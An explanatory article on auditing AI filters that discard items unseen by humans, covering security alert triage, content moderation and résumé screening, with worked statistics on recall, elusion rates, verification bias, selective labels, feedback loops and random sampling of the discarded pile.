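# Auditing what AI filters discard: how to find errors that no one sees

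## What an AI filter does and which of its errors leave no trace

An AI filter decides which items in a large stream a person will look at. The items may be security alerts, social media posts, chest X-rays, job applications or the transcripts of other AI systems at work. Organisations use filters because they can't afford to have people review everything. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of language models used to process security alerts, reports that security teams handle tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

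The practice is older than today's models. Lawyers who have to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit have long trained software to rank the whole collection. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) describe a common next step, which is to pick a cut-off point and treat the documents at or above it as relevant and the rest as not relevant. Some of the vocabulary for checking filters comes from this legal work.

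### Score, threshold, split

An AI filter uses a model to score each incoming item, then sends the items on one side of a threshold to a human. These are the surfaced items. The rest form the discarded pile, which some papers call the excluded pool. A target item is one that a competent human would have wanted to see, and a miss is a target item in the discarded pile.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, give an unusually complete account of a filter in production at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Its job is to find one kind of low-quality content. Cheap models and rules settle the easy items first, and a model that handles images and text together takes the "grey zone" they leave over. For each item this model produces two raw numbers, one for the answer "yes, low quality" and one for "no". The score is then

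s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

which always lies between 0 and 1. If s falls below the threshold, the item passes automatically. If s is at or above it, the item goes to a human reviewer.

The main policy decision is where to set the threshold. A high threshold generally sends reviewers less junk but misses more target items, as Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for a legal review product, explains. A low one does the reverse. Surfacing everything would eliminate misses, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, but then the filter would save no work. Anyone who sets a useful threshold therefore normally accepts some misses in advance. The Pinterest team chose theirs to meet a limit on the miss rate. The deployed system passes about 42% of grey-zone items without routine review,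 and the team estimates that it lets through about 13% of the low-quality items in that zone.

### Three filters at work

**Alert triage.** Microsoft offers an AI agent, a program that works through a task without step-by-step human input, to investigate security alerts as they arrive. The agent closes alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it judges an alert malicious. The target items here are alerts set off by real attacks, and a miss is one that the agent closes. The product began with emails that employees had reported as suspicious. According to *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, more than 90% of those reports are false alarms in most organisations, and the agent resolves them so that analysts don't have to sort through each one.

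The agent files a closed alert under "False Positive", meaning that the original alert was wrong. If the attack was real, the agent's error is a false negative, but the records list it under "False Positive".

**Content moderation.** The target item is a harmful post that a moderator would have wanted to deal with. A miss is such a post that stays up without a moderator seeing it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes how commercial moderation services return a score and let customers set the threshold, so that they can send borderline posts to a person or delete everything above the threshold. Automatic deletion is another way for a post to bypass moderators, though its author may well notice that it has gone.

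A complaint from a user doesn't guarantee a human reader either. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that when its technology can analyse a reported post, it will "automatically take action—or not". Language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at the company, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

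Résumé-screening software extracts the text of each résumé, turns it into a list of numbers, and measures how close that list is to the one for the job description. Some systems instead ask a language model for a recommendation. Recruiters then get a shortlist (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). The target item is a qualified applicant, and a miss is one whose application no recruiter opens.

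How often that happens is in dispute. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a proposed class action against a hiring-software company, allege that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5, that employers typically review only the highly ranked ones, and that lower-ranked candidates are often discarded before any human looks at their application. Bloomberg Government reports that Eightfold denies the allegations. The case started in a California state court and had moved to federal court by late April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

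### A ranked list is also a filter

A ranking keeps every item on the list, but it still discards items if the user reads only the top. A recruiter who stops after fifty names has discarded number fifty-one. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an evaluation of CV-screening models, uses both a threshold and a ranking: each CV gets a score from 0 to 100, which is converted to a label of "fit" or "not fit", and the CVs are also ranked so that one can take the top k. An applicant can therefore be labelled a fit and still fall below the cut.

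When a filter uses a fixed threshold, the staff's workload rises and falls with the number of items coming in. When it ranks items instead, the staff read as many as they can from the top, so the cut-off moves. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates this kind of ranking. It divides the number of tweets that the moderators for a language can read by the number of tweets in that language, and surfaces that top fraction by predicted hatefulness. If the number of tweets doubles and nobody hires more moderators, the fraction halves. More hateful tweets may then go unread, even though nobody chose a stricter cut-off.

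Meta prioritizes posts for human review by severity, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. A harmful post that ranks low enough could wait in such a queue indefinitely, leaving no decision to audit.

### Four outcomes and a worked example

A hypothetical filter receives 1,000,000 items a month, surfaces 20,000 and discards 980,000. The stream contains 2,000 target items, of which the filter surfaces 1,800 and misses 200.

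| | Surfaced: a human looks | Discarded: no human looks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target item** | Hit (true positive): 1,800 | Miss (false negative): 200 | 2,000 |
| **Not a target item** | False alarm (false positive): 18,200 | Correct discard (true negative): 979,800 | 998,000 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures follow from the table.

| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
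|---|---|---|
| Prevalence ("richness" in legal review) | Target items ÷ all items | 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2% |
| Recall ("sensitivity" in medicine) | Surfaced target items ÷ all target items | 1,800 ÷ 2,000 = 90% |
| Precision | Surfaced target items ÷ all surfaced items | 1,800 ÷ 20,000 = 9% |
| Elusion rate | Misses ÷ all discarded items | 200 ÷ 980,000 ≈ 0.02% |

Even at 9% precision, the filter greatly reduces how much someone has to read to find a target item. About one in every 11 surfaced items is a target, compared with one in every 500 in the raw stream.

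The elusion rate, by contrast, makes a filter look better than it is, because almost any pile of discards is nearly all junk when target items are rare. Relativity describes it as the "error rate of the discard pile", so a rate of 0.02% means that 99.98% of the discards were correct. If the filter broke and discarded everything, its elusion rate would be 0.2%, and 99.8% of its discards would still be correct even though its recall would be zero.

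Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the same warning with different numbers. If 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5% of the whole stream, the audit guarantees only that recall is at least 50%. You therefore need to know the prevalence to interpret an elusion rate.

In practice, the operator doesn't have the full table. The operator knows how many items came in and how many the filter surfaced, and after review also knows that there were 1,800 hits and 18,200 false alarms. That is enough to compute precision. Recall, prevalence and the elusion rate all depend on the 200 misses, which routine review doesn't count.

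### Why a false alarm gets corrected and a miss does not

The 18,200 false alarms only add review work, because each one reaches a person who can mark it as wrong. The 200 misses never reach a reviewer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call missed items "irrecoverable" because nobody downstream can review them, label them, or train a later model on them.

*The Unverified Negatives*, an essay on diagnostic AI by dgdalisay, describes the same imbalance in tuberculosis screening. If the software flags a person's chest X-ray, a health worker collects a sputum sample, and a molecular test determines whether the person has tuberculosis. People the software clears go home untested if they have no symptoms and belong to no known risk group.

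Even when an error leaves no trace, the filter has often logged the decision itself. Microsoft's agent stores a verdict and an explanation for every alert it processes, and an analyst who opens a closed case can change the classification. But nobody has to open it, and such a log doesn't show which closures were wrong. In the worked example, 200 of the 980,000 entries would be wrong, and all 980,000 would carry the same label.

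This probably also affects how people tune filters. Reviewers see false alarms all day and complain about them, but no one complains about misses, so raising the threshold will tend to look like an improvement to everyone involved.

### How invisible a miss is

Some misses are discovered later because they cause harm. A cancer that a scan filter passed over grows until it causes symptoms, or an attacker whose alert the system closed steals data and somebody notices it is gone. These discoveries come late, and people may not trace them back to the filter. A missed tuberculosis patient may return as a more advanced case, dgdalisay argues, but the screening programme has no way to connect that case to the software. If the programme finds fewer patients than it should, its managers are left to attribute the shortfall to problems elsewhere in the health system.

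Other misses come to light when a bystander objects, such as a reader who reports a harmful post, or when someone installs a better detector. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, reports that a new AI system found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had caught. Presumably, similar attempts had been getting through uncounted before then.

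When a filter rejects a good job applicant, the mistake leaves almost no trace and may never be discovered. An employer who never interviews the applicant doesn't find out how that person would have done in the job. The applicant knows only that no offer came, and has little way of telling whether a recruiter or a score was responsible.

A wrongly removed post, by contrast, is a false alarm that the system acted on without a human check. This error is at least partly visible because the post's author can object. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 206,724 post labels that the social network's moderation service later reversed. Many of these labels were probably automatic mistakes, and the study suggests, but doesn't establish, that authors may have reported them. The median time from post to reversal was 21 hours for self-harm labels, but 44 to 47 days for spam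 labels and general warnings.

An objection also helps only if someone deals with it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian it is now harder for users to get wrongful removals fixed. Meta replied that people can appeal. If the employees are right, even the number of successful appeals is an unreliable measure of the number of wrongful removals.

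### What ends up in the data

Human reviewers therefore mostly judge items on one side of the threshold. At Pinterest, reviewers label escalated items by default, while automatically passed items get labels mainly through audit samples. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on such feedback can amplify a model's blind spots. This kind of distortion is called verification bias, and it arises when an item's chance of being checked depends on the filter's decision.

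In the worked example, a team that counts only the target items it has seen will find 1,800, all of them surfaced, and could report 100% recall. The true recall is 90%, because the filter discarded another 200 target items. The team's records would look the same if the filter had discarded 1,800 target items and recall were 50%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labelling more surfaced items, however many, cannot rule that out.

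To get better evidence, an auditor can sample the discarded pile and have a person judge whether each sampled item is a target item. Each judgement is an audit label. The auditor can also insert a planted case, a known target item, into the stream and check whether the filter surfaces it.

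## Why checking the surfaced items cannot reveal the misses

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labelling more surfaced items doesn't help reveal the misses, however a team analyses the labels. The team can learn about the misses only by adding an assumption or bringing in information from elsewhere.

### Two worlds, one set of data

The filter in the worked example discards 980,000 of 1,000,000 items, and reviewers find 1,800 targets among the 20,000 it surfaces. If the items are security alerts, 200 of the discarded ones might have come from real attacks, or all 980,000 might have. The surfaced alerts and the reviewers' labels are identical in both cases. The discarded alerts also have the same text and scores, and nobody has labelled them.

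Any calculation the team runs therefore gets the same input in both worlds and returns the same output. If that output is meant to be a safe upper limit on the number of misses, it must hold in the second world too, so it can't be lower than 980,000.

In symbols, let g(x) = 1 if the filter surfaces item x and g(x) = 0 if it discards it, and let Y = 1 for a target item. Two quantities matter:

- p₀ = P(g(X) = 0), the share of the stream that the filter discards
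- r = P(Y = 1, g(X) = 0), the share of the stream that consists of misses

A procedure looks at the filter's decisions, any amount of unlabelled data and any number of labels on surfaced items, then returns an upper limit T on r. Call it valid if P(r ≤ T) ≥ 1 − δ whatever the true pattern of targets, where δ is the tolerated chance of error. Proposition 3 states that every valid procedure also satisfies

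P(T ≥ p₀) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof compares the real world with one in which the surfaced items keep their labels but every discarded item is a target, so that r equals p₀. In that second world, validity requires T to be at least p₀ with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the procedure can't distinguish the two worlds, T is also at least p₀ with the same probability in the real one.

In the example, p₀ is 0.98 and r is 0.0002. With δ at 5%, a valid procedure must return a limit of 98% of the stream or higher at least 95% of the time. The team could have got the 98% figure by counting its discards.

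The argument works for any number of misses between the first world's and the second's, so it doesn't depend on the implausible case in which all 980,000 closed alerts were attacks. A plausible 5,000 misses, for example, would put recall at 26% and produce exactly the same review data as 200 misses. Labelling even a modest random sample of the discards would usually distinguish these two cases.

### What an assumption buys and what it costs

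The proposition concerns limits that hold whatever the discards contain. A team can get a better limit by ruling some worlds out in advance.

A weak assumption, that targets are no more common among the discards than among the surfaced items, gives a lower bound on recall. The assumption is hard to dispute, because a filter that violated it would do worse than random selection. In the example, 9% of surfaced items are targets, so at most 9% of the discards are, which allows up to 88,200 misses. Recall is then at least 1,800 ÷ 90,000, or 2%, which is better than no bound but too weak to report to management.

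A much stronger assumption is that the filter's scores are accurate probabilities, even below the threshold. The team could then add up the scores of all the discards to get the expected number of misses. This gives a precise figure, but it assumes the scores are accurate for items nobody has checked, which is what is in doubt.

The economist Charles Manski calls this trade the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes as "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Manski and Molinari faced a similar gap early in the COVID-19 pandemic, because most people had never taken a test. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), they combined the test results with assumptions about the infection rate among the untested and about the accuracy of the tests. This gave them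 a range for the true infection rate, and they concluded that the true rate might be substantially higher than the reported one.

A team can also estimate the number of misses from outside information, if it is accurate enough. If the team knows from another source that 0.2% of the stream, or 2,000 items, are targets, it can subtract the 1,800 hits and get 200 misses. But a small error in the prevalence changes the result a lot. A prevalence of 0.25% would mean 700 misses and a recall of 72%, while 0.18% would mean no misses. Few organisations know the prevalence of a rare event to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

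### Verification bias and its correction

Suppose the team does check some discards. It can still get recall badly wrong by handling the results in the obvious way.

If reviewers check only surfaced items, apparent recall is 100%. Suppose they also check a random 1% of the discards, or 9,800 items, and find 2 misses. Pooling everything they checked gives 1,800 surfaced targets out of 1,802 known targets, or 99.9% recall. True recall is 90%. The pooled figure is too high because reviewers checked every surfaced item but only one discard in a hundred, so each miss they found represents about a hundred.

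The standard repair is the Begg–Greenes correction, named after the two researchers who proposed it for medical tests. It divides each count by the share of its pile that someone checked:

corrected recall = (H ÷ f₁) / (H ÷ f₁ + M ÷ f₀)

Here H is the number of targets found among checked surfaced items, M is the number of misses found among checked discards, and f₁ and f₀ are the shares of surfaced items and discards that were checked. In the example, f₁ is 1 and f₀ is 0.01, so the 2 misses scale up to an estimated 200 (2 ÷ 0.01), and corrected recall is 1,800 ÷ 2,000, or 90%.

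The correction can reverse a conclusion. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Counting only people with biopsies, the scan finds 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. After correction, the sensitivity is 57%. The scan's specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, rises from 58% to 91%. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies the correction to a real test, which examines cells drawn from breast lumps with a fine needle, and its sensitivity falls from 97% to 86%.

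Medical researchers often overlooked the problem. Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. The problem still affects evaluations of AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) lists among its main limitations that people with normal X-rays and little sign of disease didn't routinely get the laboratory test.

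The correction assumes that, within each pile, reviewers are equally likely to check targets and non-targets. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Drawing the checked discards at random guarantees it, but it generally fails when people have a reason to check particular items. Suppose the 9,800 checked discards were ones that users had complained about, and reviewers found 20 misses among them. Multiplying by 100 would give 2,000 misses and a recall of 47%, far below the true 90%, because the complaints made reviewers more likely to check misses.

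A prostate cancer study shows how little data an estimate of missed cases can rest on. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who had each taken three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had detected a lesion. The Begg–Greenes formula uses his result to estimate the results of the other 220, so it counts no cancers among them if his biopsy is clear and 220 if it isn't. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random sample of people who test negative.

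Even with random selection, an estimate based on only a few misses is imprecise. In the worked example, finding 1 miss instead of 2 would raise corrected recall from 90% to 95%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% got the definitive test, and measured the screening test by its AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true AUC was 0.75. In five repetitions on the same 5,000 people, the number of false negatives found varied between 0 and 4, and the corrected AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. The correction was right on average over many repetitions, but a real study is run only once, so its estimate can be far off.

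### When the outcome never happens

In the cases so far, someone could have looked up whether each discard was a mistake. In lending and hiring, rejecting an applicant often prevents the outcome that would show whether the decision was wrong. A bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

The selective labels problem, named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), occurs when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The paper's main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the recorded outcomes come only from defendants who seemed safe to judges. Similarly, an auditor of a résumé filter can judge whether a rejected applicant looked qualified, but not how well that person would have done the job.

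D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved. Without further assumptions, one can only calculate two extremes, in which all of those extra borrowers repay or all default. The more often the system would approve people whom the officers refused, the further apart these extremes are.

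The two kinds of error also affect different people. A bad loan costs the lender money, so the lender sees it, but a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant and doesn't appear in the data.

Statistics can make up for the missing outcomes under certain conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers partly by assuming that outcomes are missing at random after accounting for the recorded facts about each case. A human judge may break this assumption by reacting to something that nobody wrote down. An AI filter is less likely to break it, since its operator usually knows every input the filter used.

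The second assumption is "strict overlap", which requires every kind of case to have some real chance of getting through. An AI filter with a fixed threshold meets this assumption less well than the judge does, because cases below the threshold have no chance of getting through. That leaves no similar accepted cases on which to base an estimate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) finds that standard corrections for selection bias often fail on selective labels even when no relevant information is missing from the record, and the lack of overlap may help explain why. Letting a few low-scoring cases through at random would restore the overlap, though doing so has drawbacks.

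### How retraining entrenches a blind spot

Most teams retrain their filters on recent data. If labels exist only for surfaced items, each new version learns only from items that the previous version surfaced.

Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* that when a wrongly accepted borrower defaults, the default enters the training data and the model learns to refuse similar applicants. A wrongly refused borrower generates no data, so the model can settle into what they call a "self-fulfilling" false rejection loop, where it keeps refusing the people whose repayments would have corrected it. The problem can be worse for an alert filter if the team treats every closed alert as a confirmed false alarm, because each miss then enters the training set with the wrong label.

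The best-known studies of such loops concern predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated one such product, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, using police records and an estimate of where drug users lived. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions drifted far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

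Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, then used a simple model to prove why this happens. A town has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour per area. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

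If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, practically all patrols go to B in the long run. The records then show almost none of the crime in area A, even though almost half of all crime happens there.

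Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. How much they help depends on their weight in the data. With the same two crime rates and reports that reflect them accurately, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives area A 46% of patrols, close to its 48% share of the crime, if reports and officers' discoveries count equally. If reports have only 1% of the weight, area A gets 9%.

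Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Insurers typically investigate the claims that their model rates as most likely to be fraudulent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates what a model learns from this practice. The model had to learn how strongly each of a claim's two characteristics pointed to fraud. It always chose claims with the maximum value for both, which show only the combined effect, so after 1,000 investigations its estimates had settled on wrong values. The estimates reached the right values when the simulated insurer instead picked claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked.

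*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the most extreme example. In it, every applicant deserves acceptance. One group makes up 90% of applicants and the other 10%, and the model has a single adjustable number, which can't go below zero. Training on all applicants sets that number to zero, and the model accepts everyone. But if the number starts above zero, the model accepts only the smaller group. Retraining on only those it accepted then raises the number to its maximum, and the model keeps rejecting the other 90% with more confidence than before.

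The example uses a model too crude to describe both groups, so it proves only how bad the problem can get. The other results also come from simplified models and simulations, and none measures how often deployed filters get stuck this way.

### Dashboard figures that don't measure misses

The rejecting model in the last example would look very good on a dashboard that reports precision. Everyone it accepts deserves acceptance, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is 10%.

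Precision and two other popular measures, the number of harms caught and the rate at which reviewers agree, depend only on surfaced items. By the two-worlds argument, all three are the same no matter how many targets the filter discards. They can also improve while the filter gets worse. The table compares the worked example with two hypothetical later months.

| | Original month | Team raises the threshold | Number of targets doubles |
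|---|---|---|---|
| Items surfaced | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harms caught | 1,800 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Precision | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Misses (not on the dashboard) | 200 | 500 | 1,600 |
| Recall (not on the dashboard) | 90% | 75% | 60% |

In the last column, attackers have doubled their attempts using a method that the filter often misses. Harms caught are up by a third and precision has improved, so a manager could easily mistake this for the filter's best month.

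High agreement between reviewers means that they apply the same standard to the items they see, and every estimate of precision depends on this. But agreement can't show what the filter missed, because two reviewers could agree on all 20,000 surfaced items without opening any of the discarded ones.

Complaints are different because they come from outside the filter, so in principle they carry some information about misses. If one miss in a hundred led to a complaint, 200 misses a month would produce about 2 complaints, and 1,800 would produce about 18. But to estimate misses from complaints, the team has to know that rate, which it can't learn without finding misses some other way. The rate can also change without anyone noticing, for instance when a company moves its complaint form to a page that fewer people find.

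## What a random sample of the discarded pile can prove

Unlike complaints, a random sample of the discards finds misses at a rate the auditor sets. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 of the 980,000 discards in the worked example, chosen uniformly at random. Each miss then has about a 0.3% chance of being reviewed, whatever its kind or cause. The auditor can use this to bound the number of misses without assuming anything about the filter.

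### When the sample is clean

Call a sample clean if it contains no misses, and let q be the elusion rate. A randomly chosen discard is not a miss with probability 1 − q, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − q)^n. The auditor picks a tolerated chance of error α, usually 5%, and works out the elusion rate at which a clean sample would be exactly that unlikely:

(1 − q)^n = α, so q = 1 − α^(1/n)

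If a random sample of n discarded items contains none that were wrongly discarded, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is at most about 3/n. The numerator is about 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% describes the method, which will produce a clean sample at most one time in twenty when a filter's elusion rate is above the limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular filter is below the limit. That chance also depends on how good the filter was likely to be before the audit.

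Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the sample sizes in the first three rows of this table. The rest follows from the formula and the worked example.

| Elusion rate to rule out | Clean labels needed | Misses at that rate in the example | Recall guaranteed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49,000 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 299 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 980 | 65% |
| 0.02% | about 14,680 | 200 | 90% |

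If the team labels 3,000 randomly chosen discarded items and finds no misses, it can conclude that the whole pile contains at most about 978. It knows of 1,800 hits, so recall is at least 1,800 ÷ 2,778, or about 65%. Even after that much reading, the team can't rule out that the filter misses about a third of its targets.

Ruling out 200 misses takes about 14,680 clean labels, and this team would probably not get them. Its filter has 200 misses, so a sample of that size would contain about 3 of them on average and would come up clean only 5% of the time. To have an even chance of passing this test for 90% recall, a filter could have no more than about 45 misses, which is a recall of nearly 98%.

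The smaller sample is much easier to pass. A sample of 3,000 would contain none of the 200 misses about 54% of the time, so a clean result doesn't prove very much.

### When the sample contains misses

If reviewers find k misses among n discards, the auditor can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest elusion rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer misses is at least α. With k = 0 it reduces to the formula above. The bound uses exact binomial probabilities, whereas the usual "plus or minus" formulas use a bell-curve approximation that works badly when k is 0, 1 or 2.

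This is what a sample of 3,000 could show in the worked example:

| Misses found | Best estimate of all misses | Upper limit at 95% (approx.) | Estimated recall | Recall guaranteed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 978 | 100% | 65% |
| 1 | 327 | 1,549 | 85% | 54% |
| 2 | 653 | 2,055 | 73% | 47% |
| 3 | 980 | 2,531 | 65% | 42% |

The true recall of 90% falls in the gap between the first two estimates.

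The binomial calculation treats the draws as if the auditor put each item back before picking the next. Real audits don't label the same item twice, and the exact calculation for that case uses the hypergeometric distribution. If a pile of N₀ discards contains m misses, a sample of n is clean with probability

C(N₀ − m, n) / C(N₀, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The upper limit is then the largest m for which k or fewer misses would still have a probability of at least α.

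The binomial formula ignores the size of the pile, which hardly matters when the pile is big. In the worked example, accounting for size lowers the limit after a clean sample of 3,000 from 978 misses to 976. But it matters when the sample is a large share of the pile. If a filter discards only 1,000 items and reviewers read them all, make no mistakes and find no misses, then there are none, yet the binomial formula would still allow for 2.

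### Getting from elusion to recall

An elusion rate has to be multiplied by the size of the pile before it says anything about recall. With H hits, N₀ discards and an elusion rate e,

recall = H / (H + e × N₀)

When targets are rare, N₀ is so large that even a tiny elusion rate e matters. Relativity rounds this rate to the nearest tenth of a percent, so it would show 0.0% for the filter in the worked example. It reports recall separately, which is the more informative figure.

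The formula assumes that the team knows H because someone has reviewed every surfaced item. Often nobody has, for instance when moderators get through only part of their queue. The auditor can then take a random sample from each pile. The surfaced sample gives a lower limit L on the number of hits, the discarded sample gives an upper limit U on the number of misses, and

recall ≥ L / (L + U)

Since either limit could be wrong, the two chances of error have to add up to the total that the auditor tolerates.

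Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through a case in which a filter surfaces 30,000 of 100,000 sentences and discards the other 70,000. Reviewers label 300 discarded sentences and find no targets, so the filter missed at most 853 targets. They also label 500 surfaced sentences and find 100 targets, so the surfaced pile contains at least 4,983. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so recall is at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or 85%, with 95% confidence.

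This example needs only 800 labels because targets are common. About one in five surfaced sentences is relevant, so 853 misses are few compared with the total number of targets. In the worked example, where targets make up 0.2% of the stream, 853 misses would lower recall to 68%.

Even a team that has reviewed everything it surfaced may want the second sample. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from the e-discovery association ACEDS, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already coded. Reviewers sometimes mark a target as irrelevant by mistake, and an elusion test can't catch that error because it samples only the discarded pile.

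### Why a cleverer audit can't save much

An auditor can try to use fewer labels by having an AI model pick the most suspicious discards and adjusting the search as results come in. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a limit on how far any such strategy can reduce the number of labels needed.

Take an auditor who wants to certify that a pile of N₀ discards contains fewer than m misses. The audit has to meet two conditions:

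- If there are m or more misses, wherever they are, it wrongly certifies the pile with probability at most δ.
- If there are no misses, it certifies the pile with probability at least 1 − β. (An audit that never certified anything would otherwise qualify.)

On a pile without misses, any such audit must label at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m

discards on average.

The proof compares two runs of the audit. In the first, the pile contains no misses, and the audit certifies it after labeling T discards. Before the second, someone turns m randomly chosen discards into misses. The chance that at least one of them is among the T discards the audit labeled is at most T × m / N₀. If none is, the audit gets the same labels, makes the same choices and issues the same certificate, which is now wrong. To keep the chance of a wrong certificate below δ, T has to be large.

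In the worked example, N₀ / m is 980,000 ÷ 200, or 4,900. With δ at 5%, an audit that always passes a perfect filter needs at least 4,655 labels on average. A plain random sample needs about 14,600, so even the best possible audit would need about a third as many. Sampling more heavily where misses seem likely can make an estimate more precise, but it can't provide a guarantee with fewer labels than this minimum unless the auditor assumes something about where the misses are.

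The number of labels needed grows in proportion to N₀ / m. If traffic increases tenfold and the company still wants to rule out 200 misses, it needs ten times as many labels.

### The elusion test and the number 2,399

Lawyers faced this problem early because in a US lawsuit, each side searches its own files for documents the other side is entitled to see, and the other side can't inspect what the search left out. Lawyers call the leftover documents the null set. An elusion test draws a random sample of these documents and counts how many are relevant.

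In the influential opinion *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012), US magistrate judge Andrew Peck accepted the use of software trained by lawyers to find relevant documents. Five women were suing an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for discrimination, and there were about three million emails to search. MSL proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at a cost of about $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below the cutoff.

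He approved a protocol over the plaintiffs' objections. It required MSL's lawyers to train the software in up to seven rounds, then read a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. They would show the plaintiffs every document in the sample that wasn't legally privileged, including those the lawyers considered irrelevant.

The number 2,399 comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage, the one that pollsters use. For a margin of 2 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, it gives

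1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² = 2,401

and a small correction for a collection of three million brings this down to 2,399. The two 0.5s stand for the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant.

A margin of error of two percentage points is reasonable for an election but too wide for a large discarded pile. In a pile of nearly three million emails, it amounts to almost 60,000 documents, more than MSL had offered to produce. In the worked example, it amounts to 19,600 items, nearly ten times the number of targets in the whole stream. Even a filter that discarded everything in that example would have an elusion rate of 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero at ±2%.

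The sample is more informative than its "±2%" label suggests. If all 2,399 sampled documents are clean, the exact bound limits the misses in the worked example to about 1,223, which puts the lower bound on recall at just under 60%. It is a mistake to attach the "±2%" label to this result and let readers think it applies to recall.

The legal field kept using the number 2,399 anyway, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes an "odd fixation" on it. One published rule has lawyers stop reading after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the number of relevant ones found so far, a use unrelated to the original calculation.

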